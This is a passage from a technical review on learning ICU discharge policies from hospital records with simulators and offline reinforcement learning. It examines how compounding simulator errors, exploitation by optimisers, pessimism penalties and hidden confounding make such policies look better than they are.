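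Readmissions probably make the rule look better too. Simulated patients cannot return to intensive care, but the post-discharge model was trained on real patients, 18.9% of whom returned within 90 days. The estimate therefore includes lives saved by second ICU stays but leaves out the extra days. The size of this effect is uncertain, because many of the 12% who returned within a day were probably planned readmissions. Heo and colleagues cite an unplanned readmission rate of only 1.9% within 24 hours.

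The confidence interval does not show any of this. It is 3.1 points wide for both DS1 and the natural course, although the natural course has data for every decision. The interval reflects random variation in the sample, so it can stay narrow even when a model extrapolates in the wrong direction.

### What an optimiser would choose

An optimiser choosing among these four policies would reject the strict rule, so the error that makes that rule look terrible is harmless. DS1 has lower mortality and a shorter length of stay than the natural course, so an optimiser set to reduce either or both would rank it above what doctors do now.

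The only real competitor to DS1 is the rule that discharges everyone on day 3. Its estimated mortality is 0.6 points lower than DS1's, but its average stay is 1.24 days longer. An optimiser would therefore select DS1 unless its objective weighted one death more heavily than about 207 extra days in intensive care. Above that weight, it would select the day-3 rule, which discharges every patient that day, including those on ventilators. That rule has 3,321 matching discharges, and doctors agreed with only about a fifth of the discharges it prescribes. The interval for its effect on mortality runs from 3.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher.

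So a simulator that reproduces past care well can give an absurd result for one rule and an attractive but poorly supported result for another, and an optimiser will choose the attractive one. A person can examine four policies individually and notice the problem. A search through millions would find many more like DS1, and most would be harder to recognise than a rule that sends comatose patients to the ward.

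Simha and colleagues do not recommend that hospitals use DS1. They call for more thorough clinical investigation and want clinicians to decide how to balance mortality against length of stay. They also point out that their regression models are simple and assume that the same relationships hold throughout a stay.

### Could fixed rules miss something better?

One objection to testing only given rules is that the best policy may be one nobody has thought to write down. The two dynamic rules in this study are also extreme: one keeps almost everyone and the other discharges almost everyone. Neither tests the decisions on which doctors disagree, where the data are most informative.

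A less extreme rule would be easy to construct. McWilliams and colleagues also tried counting how many of the 15 criteria a patient met, instead of requiring all of them. In one split of the data, a suitable threshold identified 60% of the patients who were ready to leave, and more than 70% of the patients it selected were ready. A researcher could test each possible threshold with the g-formula and discard those with too few matching discharges. This would still be a search, but it would cover only 15 rules, all of which any doctor could understand.

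Nie, Brunskill and Wager (2019), in *Learning When-to-Treat Policies*, show how to search a much larger class of rules without simulating each one. Their method applies to decisions that someone makes only once, such as when to start or stop a treatment. For a patient still in the unit at time $t$, it estimates the expected outcome of discharge now, $\mu_{\text{now}}$, and of discharge at the next step, $\mu_{\text{next}}$. If a policy $\pi$ discharges the patient at time $\tau$, its advantage over never discharging anyone is

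$$\Delta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=\tau}^{T}\big(\mu_{\text{now}}(t)-\mu_{\text{next}}(t)\big)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the last decision time and the average is over the courses that patients would follow if they stayed. These estimates are the same for every policy, so a computer can compare thousands of rules without fitting new models. Nie and colleagues also proved a limit on the regret, which is the gap between the chosen rule and the best one in the class.

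But the proof requires that the records include all confounders, that both actions have a reasonable chance of being chosen at every step, and that a substantial share of patients go without the action until the end of the period studied. The last condition suits watchful waiting better than intensive care, where only 13% of the stays in Simha and colleagues' cohort lasted more than a week. The researchers acknowledge that deaths are also a problem, because the method assumes that a delayed action can still be taken later.

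Another option is to ask only whether a patient should leave today or tomorrow. In *Causal Effects and Policy Learning for Intensive Care Unit Discharge Decisions*, Vogel, Cordier and Filipovic (2025) used 12,950 stays at a Swiss surgical unit to estimate how much discharging each patient a day earlier would change their risk of readmission. When beds are short, their policy would discharge the patients with the smallest estimated increase in risk. The preliminary results show how hard even this narrow question is. The estimated share of patients whose risk would fall with earlier discharge was 14% with one method and 60% with another. With the first method, most patients' estimates had standard errors between 2.5 and 12.5 percentage points, while the average readmission rate was about 9%. The researchers also found limited overlap between the patients who left and those who stayed.

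A simpler question can be answered precisely. Sani, Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects Defined by Shift Interventions*, asked what would happen if every heart-surgery patient stayed in intensive care 24 hours longer than they did. Because this is a small change from existing practice, the records are more likely to contain similar patients who stayed that long. In 5,242 hospital visits, 4.9% of patients returned to the unit. The estimated effect of the extra day on that rate lay between a fall of 0.43 percentage points and a rise of 0.47. Even at the favourable end, the hospital would need about 230 extra ICU days to prevent one readmission. However, the study excluded patients who died, and an average effect near zero could hide a large effect on a few patients.

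## Whether small prediction errors stay small once a policy is optimised

A simulator that predicts recorded patients well can still produce a bad policy, for three reasons. First, errors accumulate over a rollout, because each simulated half-day starts from the output of the one before. Second, a new policy creates cases that are rare in the records, such as patients who are well enough to leave but stay another week. Accuracy on recorded patients is a poor guide to accuracy in these cases. Third, an optimiser compares many actions and picks those with the best predicted results, so it favours actions whose risks the model underestimates. This is called model exploitation, and it occurs even when the model's errors are random and average zero.

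### The simulation lemma

The standard result on accumulation is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 and which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) restate in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. It limits the difference between a policy's expected total cost in reality and in a model. Reality and the model must have the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$. In the simplest version, the model also has the right costs, which lie between 0 and $C$ per period. The last condition is the demanding one. For *every* state and action, the model's transition probabilities may differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$, summed over all possible next states. If a patient's true chance of improving is 50% and the model's figure is 52.5%, the chance of not improving is wrong by 2.5 points too, so $\varepsilon=0.05$. Under these conditions, the error in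 the value of any policy, from any state, is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,C}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof is short. Let $V$ be the policy's true cost and $\hat V$ its cost in the model, with transition probabilities $P$ and $\hat P$. Each cost equals the present period's cost plus the discounted cost of what follows, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$V-\hat V=\gamma\,(P-\hat P)\,V+\gamma\,\hat P\,(V-\hat V)$$

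The first term on the right is the error from predicting the next state. The model assigns at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability to the wrong states, and moving a patient to the wrong state changes the total discounted cost by at most $C/(1-\gamma)$, the total if every period had the maximum cost. The second term is the same error one period later, discounted. If $E$ is the largest error in any state, then $E\le\gamma\varepsilon C/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma E$, and solving for $E$ gives the bound.

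In the earlier example with recovering and stable patients, the discount factor was 0.95 and costs ran from 0 to 3 per period. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, each step adds an error of at most 0.95 × 0.025 × 60 = 1.425, and dividing by 0.05 gives a possible total error of 28.5. But for a recovering patient, the costs of the two decisions differ by only about 7.2 (14.25 for immediate discharge, 7.06 for waiting), so the lemma cannot guarantee that waiting is better. Because the two estimates could be wrong in opposite directions, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0063 to guarantee it. Estimating a 50% chance with a standard error of half that size would take about 25,000 recorded half-days in that one state, whereas Lejarza and colleagues had 51,675 stays for 400 states.

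The lemma is too gloomy, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. It counts another 2.5% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so after 40 steps the model would have misplaced all of it, and after 50 more than all. In fact each step can only misplace part of what is still correct. At least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ of the probability is therefore still in the right place after $t$ steps, which is 36% after 40 steps. With known costs, their bound becomes

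$$C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon/2)}\right)$$

In the example, this gives a bound of 19.3 instead of 28.5, which is still more than twice the difference between the decisions. Lobel and Parr also constructed a case in which the error equals the bound, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. A policy that is optimal in the model can be worse than the truly best policy by up to twice the bound.

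### Errors of the same size with different effects

In the worst case, the model omits a small chance per period that patients in a harmless state move to the most expensive state. Most errors do far less damage. If the model in the example puts the chance of improvement at 52.5% instead of 50%, the estimated cost of waiting falls from 7.06 to 7.00.

Now suppose that the model has the right chance of improvement but leaves out a 2.5% risk per half-day that a recovering patient dies in the unit. If a death has the same cost as a failed discharge, the true cost of waiting is 9.35, not 7.06. Both errors have $\varepsilon=0.05$, but this one has nearly forty times the effect. Waiting is still the better choice, but by a smaller margin. Lejarza and colleagues' model does leave out death in the unit altogether. An overall accuracy score is therefore of limited use unless it also shows which outcomes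 the simulator gets wrong.

### Where the new policy goes

Nobody can check the lemma's main condition for actions that doctors never took. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a version that needs less:

$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big\lVert \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

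Here $J$ and $\hat J$ are the policy's true and modelled values, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total, and $d^\pi$ describes how often the policy meets each combination of state and action in reality. The error now depends on an average over the situations that the policy actually produces. Jiang points out that it grows only linearly with the length of the horizon, which is about the best that any method trained on single steps can achieve. (Luo and colleagues call the growth quadratic because $V_{\max}$ also increases with the horizon.)

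In Jiang's view, simulators are known for runaway errors mostly because their single-step predictions are bad. Many predict one next state and are trained to minimise its distance from the true one. If two patients look identical today, but tomorrow one will be much better and the other much worse, the prediction with the smallest average error is a patient in between, who matches neither of them but may look fit for the ward. Li and colleagues' model outputs probabilities instead and is trained on their likelihood, as the theory assumes. EHR-MPC also learns probabilities, but then follows only the most likely course.

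Good training does not help with patients who are missing from the data. Suppose a model's average error over the recorded half-days is 0.01, but all of it comes from one kind of patient, who accounts for 2% of those half-days. The error for these patients is then 0.5. If a new policy keeps them longer, so that they account for 20% of its half-days, its average error is 0.10, ten times the figure from validation. Luo and colleagues give a second lemma that separates the model's error on the recorded data from the difference between the new policy and the old one. The part due to the change of policy remains even if the model predicts every recorded patient perfectly, and it becomes infinite if the policy takes an action that doctors never took in that state. Simha and colleagues' permissive rule comes close to this because few discharges match it.

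Simulators have one advantage over importance sampling, which can use only the few patients whose care matched the policy throughout their stay. A simulator needs data on each decision the policy makes but not on the whole sequence, so it can combine the start of one patient's stay with the end of another's.

A program can also limit its use of a model to situations where the model is accurate. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested this in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three and completely wrong in the fourth. Their algorithm learned where the errors were and shortened its rollouts there, and it did better than rollouts of fixed length or no model. But it learned this by making real moves in the fourth room. The equivalent for discharge would be a record of the decisions that doctors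 avoided. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. One is to return regularly to observed data, which is impossible once a patient has left the unit.

### Rollout errors in the patient world model

Li and colleagues' rollouts predicted the average length of stay almost correctly but were much less accurate about individual events. The rollouts simulate the natural course, so none of these errors comes from a new policy.

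| Within 14 days of ICU admission | Rollouts | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Started breathing support | 44.2% | 29.7% |
| Started circulatory support | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Died in the ICU | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Left the ICU alive | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| Average length of breathing support, if the record shows it stopping | 20.6 hours | 38.7 hours |
| Periods of breathing support with no recorded stop | 40.0% | 10.6% |

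A hospital that checked only bed use would have noticed none of this.

The rollouts contain 30% fewer deaths in the unit than the real courses, which is probably the most important error for discharge because it makes another day in intensive care look safer than it is. The rollouts also start breathing support too often, which makes relapses look more common and so also favours keeping patients in the unit. But simulated patients come off the ventilator in half the real time, so a policy might plan to discharge patients too soon.

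The missing ventilator stops could make a policy behave more strangely. A rule that discharges patients 12 hours after the ventilator stops would never apply to a simulated patient whose record contains no stop. A policy network might instead learn that patients routinely leave while on breathing support. The post-discharge model would then have to predict outcomes for patients of a kind that was rare in its training data. The combined effect of all these errors on an optimised policy is hard to guess, and Li and colleagues did not optimise one.

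To measure how the errors grow, they compared the frequencies of different events in rollouts and reality over the first 1, 2, 4 and up to 256 events of each course, scoring the distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After recalibration, the distance rose by about 0.04 each time the number of events doubled, or roughly 0.3 over the whole range. The step from 128 to 256 events added about as much as the step from 1 to 2, so the errors grew steadily with each doubling without accelerating. Many ICU patients leave within two days, so their rollouts are short. The drift will be worst for long-stay patients, who are often the hardest to place.

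### How an optimiser finds the errors

An optimised policy can exploit model errors even when the model is not a neural network. Suppose that discharge has the same true risk of failure, 25%, in all 400 states of a compact model, and that the records contain 20 discharges from each state. The probability of two or fewer failures in a given state is 9.1%, so by chance alone about 36 of the 400 states will have an apparent risk of 10% or less.

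In the two-state example, immediate discharge was better than waiting if the risk was below 12.4%. If waiting costs the same in all 400 states, the optimal policy will immediately discharge patients in the 36 states where the apparent risk is below 12.4%, and will wait in the rest. The average apparent risk in those 36 states is 8.5%, which gives a predicted cost of about 4.8 per patient. The true cost is 14.25, twice the cost of waiting.

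None of the 400 estimates is biased, and their average would be close to 25%, so checking the average would not reveal a problem. The bias comes from the selection, and it also makes the policy look better than any real policy could be. If all states are equally common, the policy's predicted average cost is 6.9 and its true average cost is 7.7, while the best achievable is 7.1.

More data solves this particular problem, since an error that large would hardly ever occur with 200 discharges per state. Lejarza and colleagues had about 130 stays per state on average, but some states have far fewer discharges because doctors seldom discharge patients from them, and a wrong discharge from those states does the most harm. Their correction for hospital deaths gives some protection because it raises the estimated risk for the sickest patients.

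A neural network pools information from similar patients, so chance results in a few records should affect it less than they affect a table of 400 states. But its errors extend to whole groups of similar patients, and an optimiser can search through far more combinations of history and timing than the table allows.

### A simulated trial of time steps

Exploitation is difficult to catch in real records because nobody knows the true result of the policy's choices. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) avoided this by using virtual patients in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They examined the practice of sorting irregular hospital records into equal time steps, which 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed followed.

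The study began with 12,238 real ICU patients on insulin infusions. When staff raised the insulin after a high glucose reading, the median delay was 14 minutes, so the reading and the response often fall into the same time step. A common method pairs each action with the readings from the previous step, which makes a high reading in the same step as the insulin increase it prompted appear to come after that increase. Even with one-hour steps, this method reversed the order of more than 70% of these readings and responses.

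For the trial, Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. The time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. A deliberately imperfect policy acted as the clinician and generated 10 million steps of records. The researchers then trained three algorithms on the original records and on copies with steps of 10 minutes, two hours or four hours, with 50 training runs for each combination. They tested the policies on six virtual patients kept out of training.

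One of the three algorithms only imitates the decisions in the data, while the other two try to improve on them. Those two clearly beat the simulated clinician when trained on the original records. When trained on data in four-hour steps, all three did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the policies from the original records. Off-policy evaluation did not detect the failure. It was fairly accurate on the original data, but on the two-hour and four-hour data it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Frost and colleagues think the algorithms chose actions that looked good only because of the distorted timing, and the evaluation contained the same distortion.

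The 60% does not carry over to discharge, because these algorithms learn directly from records without a simulator and insulin acts much faster than a decision to change wards. The mechanism might still apply, since both Lejarza and colleagues and Simha and colleagues use 12-hour steps. Suppose Anna gets worse at noon and her doctor cancels her discharge at one o'clock. If a model pairs this decision with the previous half-day's readings, Anna will appear in its data as a patient who looked well, stayed in the unit and *then* got worse, which counts against keeping patients like her.

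Using very short steps does not solve the problem. Policies trained on the 10-minute copies also did worse than those trained on the original records, perhaps because more decisions give a policy more chances to drift into unfamiliar situations. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals, which Li and colleagues' model can do in principle.

### Pessimism

The usual defence against exploitation is pessimism, which makes an action look worse where the model is unreliable. An early and influential version, *MOPO* (2020), replaces the reward $r$ with

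$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty about action $a$ in state $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, $u$ usually comes from training several models on the same data and measuring how much they disagree. If $u$ really does limit the model's error, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low. It may be much worse than a policy that goes elsewhere.

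In the example with 400 states, a pessimistic method could replace each apparent risk with the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For zero, one and two failures in 20 discharges, this gives 13.9%, 21.6% and 28.3%. All three are above 12.4%, so the policy waits in all 36 misleading states. But it would also wait in a state where the true risk was 5%, because it takes 23 discharges without a failure to bring the upper end below 12.4%, and there are only 20. Waiting isn't a safe default either, since the records contain few healthy patients who stayed for weeks. A sensible pessimistic method would also penalise uncertainty about waiting, and leave the decision to the doctor when there is little data on either option.

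The closest medical test of pessimism concerns a pump that supports a failing heart. Doctors lower the pump's level in steps as the patient recovers. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a method called CORMPO for this decision in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, with funding from Abiomed, which makes such pumps. They argue that penalties like MOPO's confuse patients unlike any in the data with familiar patients whose condition simply fluctuates a lot. CORMPO instead estimates how densely the records cover each combination of condition and pump level, and sets

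$$u(s,a)=\tau-\log p(s,a)$$

where $p$ is the estimated density and $\tau$ a threshold. Combinations below the threshold incur a penalty, and very common ones receive a small bonus.

The data came from 379 patients. Each policy chose a pump level every hour for six simulated hours, and a learned simulator predicted the patient's response.

| Policy | Reward for stable blood pressure, heart rate and pulse (higher is better) | Abrupt changes of pump level (lower is better) | Weaning score (higher is better) |
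|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Simulator training without a penalty | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

MOPO did slightly worse than the same kind of training without a penalty for uncertainty, though the difference is small compared with the variation between training runs (about 0.13). So such a penalty does not guarantee a better policy. CORMPO did better than the doctors on all three measures.

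But Tumay and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the same simulator that produced these scores, so that choice may have reintroduced exploitation of the simulator's errors. When they simulated the doctors' own decisions and compared the results with what had really happened, the simulator mostly overstated the reward, by up to 60%, while CORMPO's advantage over the doctors is only 23%. The ranking could still be right if the simulator overstates both rewards equally, but an optimised policy has more opportunity to benefit from the simulator's errors. The simulator was also less accurate when the pump level changed (an average error of 7.47, against 4.90 when it did not), and predicting the effect of those changes matters most for a weaning policy. With a different density estimator, CORMPO's reward fell to 0.516, below the doctors'.

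Some researchers doubt that pessimism is the right approach. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave several pessimistic methods the true dynamics in place of a learned model. The methods failed in most of the test environments, even though there were no model errors left to penalise. The proposed explanation is that these methods use short rollouts and estimate the value of what comes after, and this estimate can be far too high for states that occur only at the end of a rollout.

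In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train a policy on many plausible models at once, with no penalty, and let rollouts continue for hundreds of steps unless uncertainty becomes too high. Long rollouts accumulate more error but depend less on the value estimate at the end. On 33 standard datasets, none of them medical, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven.

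The argument for long rollouts may well apply to discharge, because a short rollout would end in a value estimate rather than the outcome that matters. The rest of the method is harder to transfer, because its policy does well on poor data partly by trying unfamiliar actions after deployment and learning from the results. A bad attempt in a game loses a few points, but an ICU patient may die if an experimental discharge fails.

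### Errors that pessimism cannot detect

All these penalties rely on the assumption that a model is most wrong where data are scarce or where several models disagree. CORMPO's guarantee explicitly requires the error to be small wherever the records are dense. Confounding breaks this assumption because it can make a model wrong even where records are dense and the models agree.

Suppose that half of the patients with Anna's readings have the unrecorded weak cough from the earlier example. If all the patients with her readings went to the ward, discharge would fail for 20% of those with a weak cough and 4% of those with a strong one, or 12% overall. Doctors discharge 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, so the failure rate among the patients they discharge is 5.6%. With 1,000 such discharges on record, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. Several networks trained on these records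 would all estimate a risk near 5.6%, so they would disagree little, and a density penalty would become a bonus. In the first example about Anna, keeping her was the better choice if her risk was above about 11%. Her risk here is 12%, but the pessimistic policy sends her to the ward because the estimated risk is about 5.6%, with little measured uncertainty.

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) proposes a separate penalty for this kind of error. It compares models that fit the records equally well but make different assumptions about the hidden factor, and penalises actions whose estimated value varies between them. In a sepsis simulation where the hidden factor was diabetes, this variation was greatest for vasopressors, the only treatment that diabetes confounded. A weak penalty had almost no effect, and a very strong one ruled out good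 treatments along with bad ones. The right strength depends on how much the hidden factor influences doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, which cannot be determined from the records.

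## Whether records of past care show what a different decision would do

More records reduce errors from chance, and a better network reduces errors from a crude model, but neither removes confounding. A confounded model can perfectly describe what happened to the patients doctors chose to discharge and still be wrong about what would happen if a new policy discharged patients those doctors would have kept.

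In the earlier example of a unit with "recovering" and "stable" patients, discharge failed for 25% of recovering patients, so sending one to the ward at once cost 14.25, while waiting until she was stable cost 7.06. Suppose that 25% is the average of two equally sized groups, robust patients with a 10% risk of failed discharge and frail patients with a 40% risk. Doctors can tell them apart at the bedside, but their recorded readings are identical. The doctors discharge every robust patient at once and keep every frail patient until she is stable, when her risk falls to 10%.

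The recovering patients discharged in these records were all robust, so the model learns a risk of 10% and predicts a cost of 0.95 × 0.10 × 60 = 5.70 for immediate discharge. This is less than the 7.06 cost of waiting, so the model's optimal policy discharges everyone in the state, including frail patients. The true average cost of that policy is 14.25, about twice the cost of waiting. The doctors' own policy costs 5.70 for robust patients and 7.06 for frail ones. Its average of 6.38 is the lowest any policy could achieve, and switching to the model's policy more than doubles it.

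Testing against held-out records would not reveal the mistake. About 10% of the held-out discharges would fail, as predicted, and with 10,000 recorded discharges the standard error of the estimated risk is only 0.3 percentage points. Records from another hospital would also match the prediction if its doctors made the same distinction.

In symbols, let $x$ be the recorded condition and $u$ the part that only the doctor sees. A model trained on past discharges estimates

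$$P(\text{failure}\mid x,\text{discharged})=\sum_u P(\text{failure}\mid x,u,\text{discharge})\,P(u\mid x,\text{discharged})$$

To evaluate a policy that discharges everyone with condition $x$, the last factor should be $P(u\mid x)$, the mix of all patients with that condition. In the example, robust patients make up 100% of those discharged but only 50% of everyone with the condition.

The estimate for waiting can also be biased. It comes only from frail patients, so if they improve more slowly than robust ones, the model will overstate the average cost of keeping a patient.

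Confounding is this strong only when doctors are very consistent. If they had also discharged one frail patient in ten, the learned risk would have been 12.7% and the predicted cost 7.25, so the policy would have delayed discharge. The records are therefore least informative about the dangers of early discharge in units where doctors most consistently avoid discharging frail patients early.

### What influences discharge but is missing from the model

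Much of what a doctor notices at the bedside never reaches the database in a usable form. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) mentions early warning signs, clinical intuition and frailty. *ICU Admission Control* (Kim, Chan and colleagues, 2015) gives the patient's cognitive state as an example of something doctors can observe but the study's data omit. When such factors are missing, discharge usually looks safer than it is, as with the weak cough in Anna's example.

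Limits on treatment can have the opposite effect. Suppose a patient and her doctors agree that she should have no more intensive care, and she goes to the ward to die in comfort. If the model doesn't include that agreement, her death will count as an unsuccessful discharge and raise the estimated risk for other patients with similar readings. If the model counts only readmissions, her discharge will count as a success, because nobody intended to bring her back. An analyst may therefore know that confounding exists but not which way it biases the estimate.

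The quality of ward care also affects the outcome. The project *Ward capacity strain* set out to test whether pressure on a ward on a patient's last day in hospital raises readmissions, since most ICU survivors pass through a ward before going home. Ward quality becomes a confounder if doctors consider it when deciding whether to discharge a patient from the ICU. If they keep borderline patients in the ICU whenever the ward is short of nurses, the recorded discharges of these patients will come mostly from days with good ward care, and the model will underestimate the risk of discharging them on days when ward care is poor.

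Bed pressure often leads to discharges that have little to do with the patient's condition. *Association Between Nighttime Discharge from the Intensive Care Unit and Hospital Mortality* attributes many night-time discharges to a shortage of beds, but the study had no occupancy data to check this. When the unit is full, the rest of the hospital is often full too, and care there may be worse.

### Treatment as a sign of illness

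A generative model can treat an action as evidence about the patient. Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, so a vasopressor entry in a record suggests that the patient is very ill. When a program inserts that entry to estimate the drug's effect, the model may instead predict what happens to a patient ill enough to need the drug.

Pickard and colleagues inserted between 1 and 20 copies of a drug's token into the record of each patient with a SOFA score of at least 6, as if doctors had given more of the drug. EHR-MPC then simulated the next 24 hours and predicted the risk of death.

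| Inserted tokens | Steroids | Vasopressors | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Pickard and colleagues describe the fall in predicted risk for steroids as consistent and monotonic, although the risk rises from 0.33 to 0.41 between two and four tokens. They conclude that the model responds differently to different drugs, and that this and its forecasting accuracy support using it to choose treatments.

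But a model's response to a treatment token may not reflect the treatment's effect. Confounding could explain why the predicted risk rises from 0.49 to 0.73 in the vasopressor results, because patients who receive ten doses in a day are usually sicker than those who receive one. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from real harm caused by the drug.

The fall for steroids is harder to explain. Trials suggest a modest benefit, but a drop from 38% to 12% would make steroids one of the most effective treatments in intensive care. Patients must live long enough to receive many doses, so the model may have learned to associate a long run of steroid entries with survival. Twenty entries in a day are also probably rare in the records, so the lowest figures are probably extrapolations. The antibiotic figures vary between 0.41 and 0.54 with no pattern, which suggests that differences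 of a few points are mostly noise.

Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for treatment confound their data, and that the model may generate unreliable patient courses for treatments that are rare in the records. When the aim is to reduce deaths, their controller will still tend to avoid drugs that doctors give to dying patients, even if those drugs help.

The same problem would arise if a program inserted a discharge token into Anna's record on day three. The model might predict her outcome as if a doctor had found her strong enough for the ward, which is the judgement the policy is supposed to replace.

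### Confounding in rollouts

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos built a small simulated ICU in which they could measure the error caused by leaving a variable out of the data. Each patient is stable, borderline, deteriorating or critical, and a doctor chooses one of three treatment intensities every hour for nine hours. Each patient also has a fixed risk profile, either low or high. The doctor sees this profile and tends to treat high-risk patients more aggressively, but the dataset omits it.

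A model fitted to these records in the ordinary way predicted the next hour well, but when the researchers simulated several hours under a fixed policy, its errors accumulated quickly and remained large. Accurate one-step prediction is therefore weak evidence that a longer simulation will be accurate when the policy no longer assigns treatments as the doctor did. Nobody could make this comparison in a real hospital, because it requires knowing the true dynamics, including the hidden profile.

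Learned simulators and compact models fitted to hospital records share this weakness. Li and colleagues do not try to estimate how a delay in care would affect survival, but choosing when to discharge a patient requires that kind of estimate.

### An apparent improvement in stroke treatment

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how confounding can make a stroke treatment policy look better than doctors. The study used records of 44,894 patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The policies chose among six combinations of drugs, mainly to prevent further clots, at two points in each patient's care. The main outcome was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

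Rhee trained policies with several versions of the reward and compared each policy's estimated value with that of the doctors' decisions. The reward also depended on what happened in the first days, and one version included a penalty for early neurological deterioration. Rhee then used another model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome. The difference should depend less on how ill the patient was at the start.

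| Reward | Estimated advantage over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, with predicted prognosis subtracted | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Both disability and deterioration, with predicted prognosis subtracted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

Most of the policy's advantage in the second row disappears once the reward no longer reflects prognosis, so the row is weaker evidence for the policy than it looks. In a separate analysis of disability after a year, the advantage also fell, from +0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding", because the outcome used as a reward contains information about how ill the patient already was.

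Even the largest three-month advantage, +0.0101, was only about 0.06 of a disability point, since one point equals 0.167 on the reward's scale. Rhee takes a whole point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The p-values come from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients, so they probably exaggerate the certainty. The adjustment was also rather unstable. When Rhee subtracted prognosis from disability but not from the deterioration penalty, the estimate fell to −0.0065.

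The adjustment could subtract too much, because the prognosis model may absorb some of the benefit of treatment. Rhee puts this loss at up to 27%, but correcting for it raises the estimate to only about +0.0045. The study is best read as finding no convincing improvement over doctors, not as proving the policy useless.

Rhee also calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the second row was 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong confounder could account for the advantage. Rhee explains that the E-value did not reveal the bias because E-values concern unrecorded factors, while this bias entered through the reward and came from severity, which the registry did record.

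The way the E-value was calculated is another reason for doubt. An E-value normally starts from a risk ratio. Rhee instead divided the estimated advantage by its standard error and took the exponential of the result, a conversion he describes as non-standard. More data would shrink the standard error and raise this E-value even if the confounding stayed the same. The E-value therefore mostly reflects statistical significance and offers no reassurance about confounding.

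A discharge study could use the subtraction test. Researchers would subtract the part of the outcome that admission data already predict. If a policy's advantage then disappeared, the advantage probably came from differences between patients. But the test can use only recorded information. The robust and frail patients in the example have identical records, so subtracting a prediction based on those records would leave the difference between their outcomes unchanged.

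### A simulated treatment with a known effect

Some evidence suggests that learned models can recover a treatment effect. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested their model, EHRFlow, on artificial patients with high blood pressure. They simulated the same population twice from the same starting point, once with blood pressure drugs and once without. The drugs lowered systolic pressure by an average of 20.48 mmHg, and the researchers checked whether EHRFlow could recover this effect.

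One version of the test used training data containing both futures of every patient, while the other used only one future per patient, as in real life. EHRFlow's estimates ranged from 18.41 to 20.41 mmHg, between 0.07 and 2.07 mmHg from the true effect. The smallest error was partly luck, since the estimates varied by about 2 mmHg between runs. The researchers had chosen the model's settings by how well it predicted outcomes, without using the true effect.

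This shows that a model trained to forecast records can sometimes represent what a treatment does. However, the simulation removes the main difficulty with real records, which is that doctors withhold drugs from patients they judge can do without them. The researchers created the untreated population by switching prescriptions off, so the treated and untreated patients were alike, as in a randomised trial, and there were plenty of both. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that it is not evidence of causal estimation from observational data.

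A more demanding version would let the simulated doctors choose treatments based on frailty, then delete frailty from the training data. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's simulated ICU works this way, and the ordinary model failed there.

### Recording more about the patient

The most direct remedy is for units to record the missing factors, such as a frailty score, any limits on treatment, the strength of a patient's cough and the staffing of the receiving ward. Learned simulators can use many such variables. A patient's long history may also reflect factors that nobody recorded directly. For instance, several earlier admissions may be a sign of frailty.

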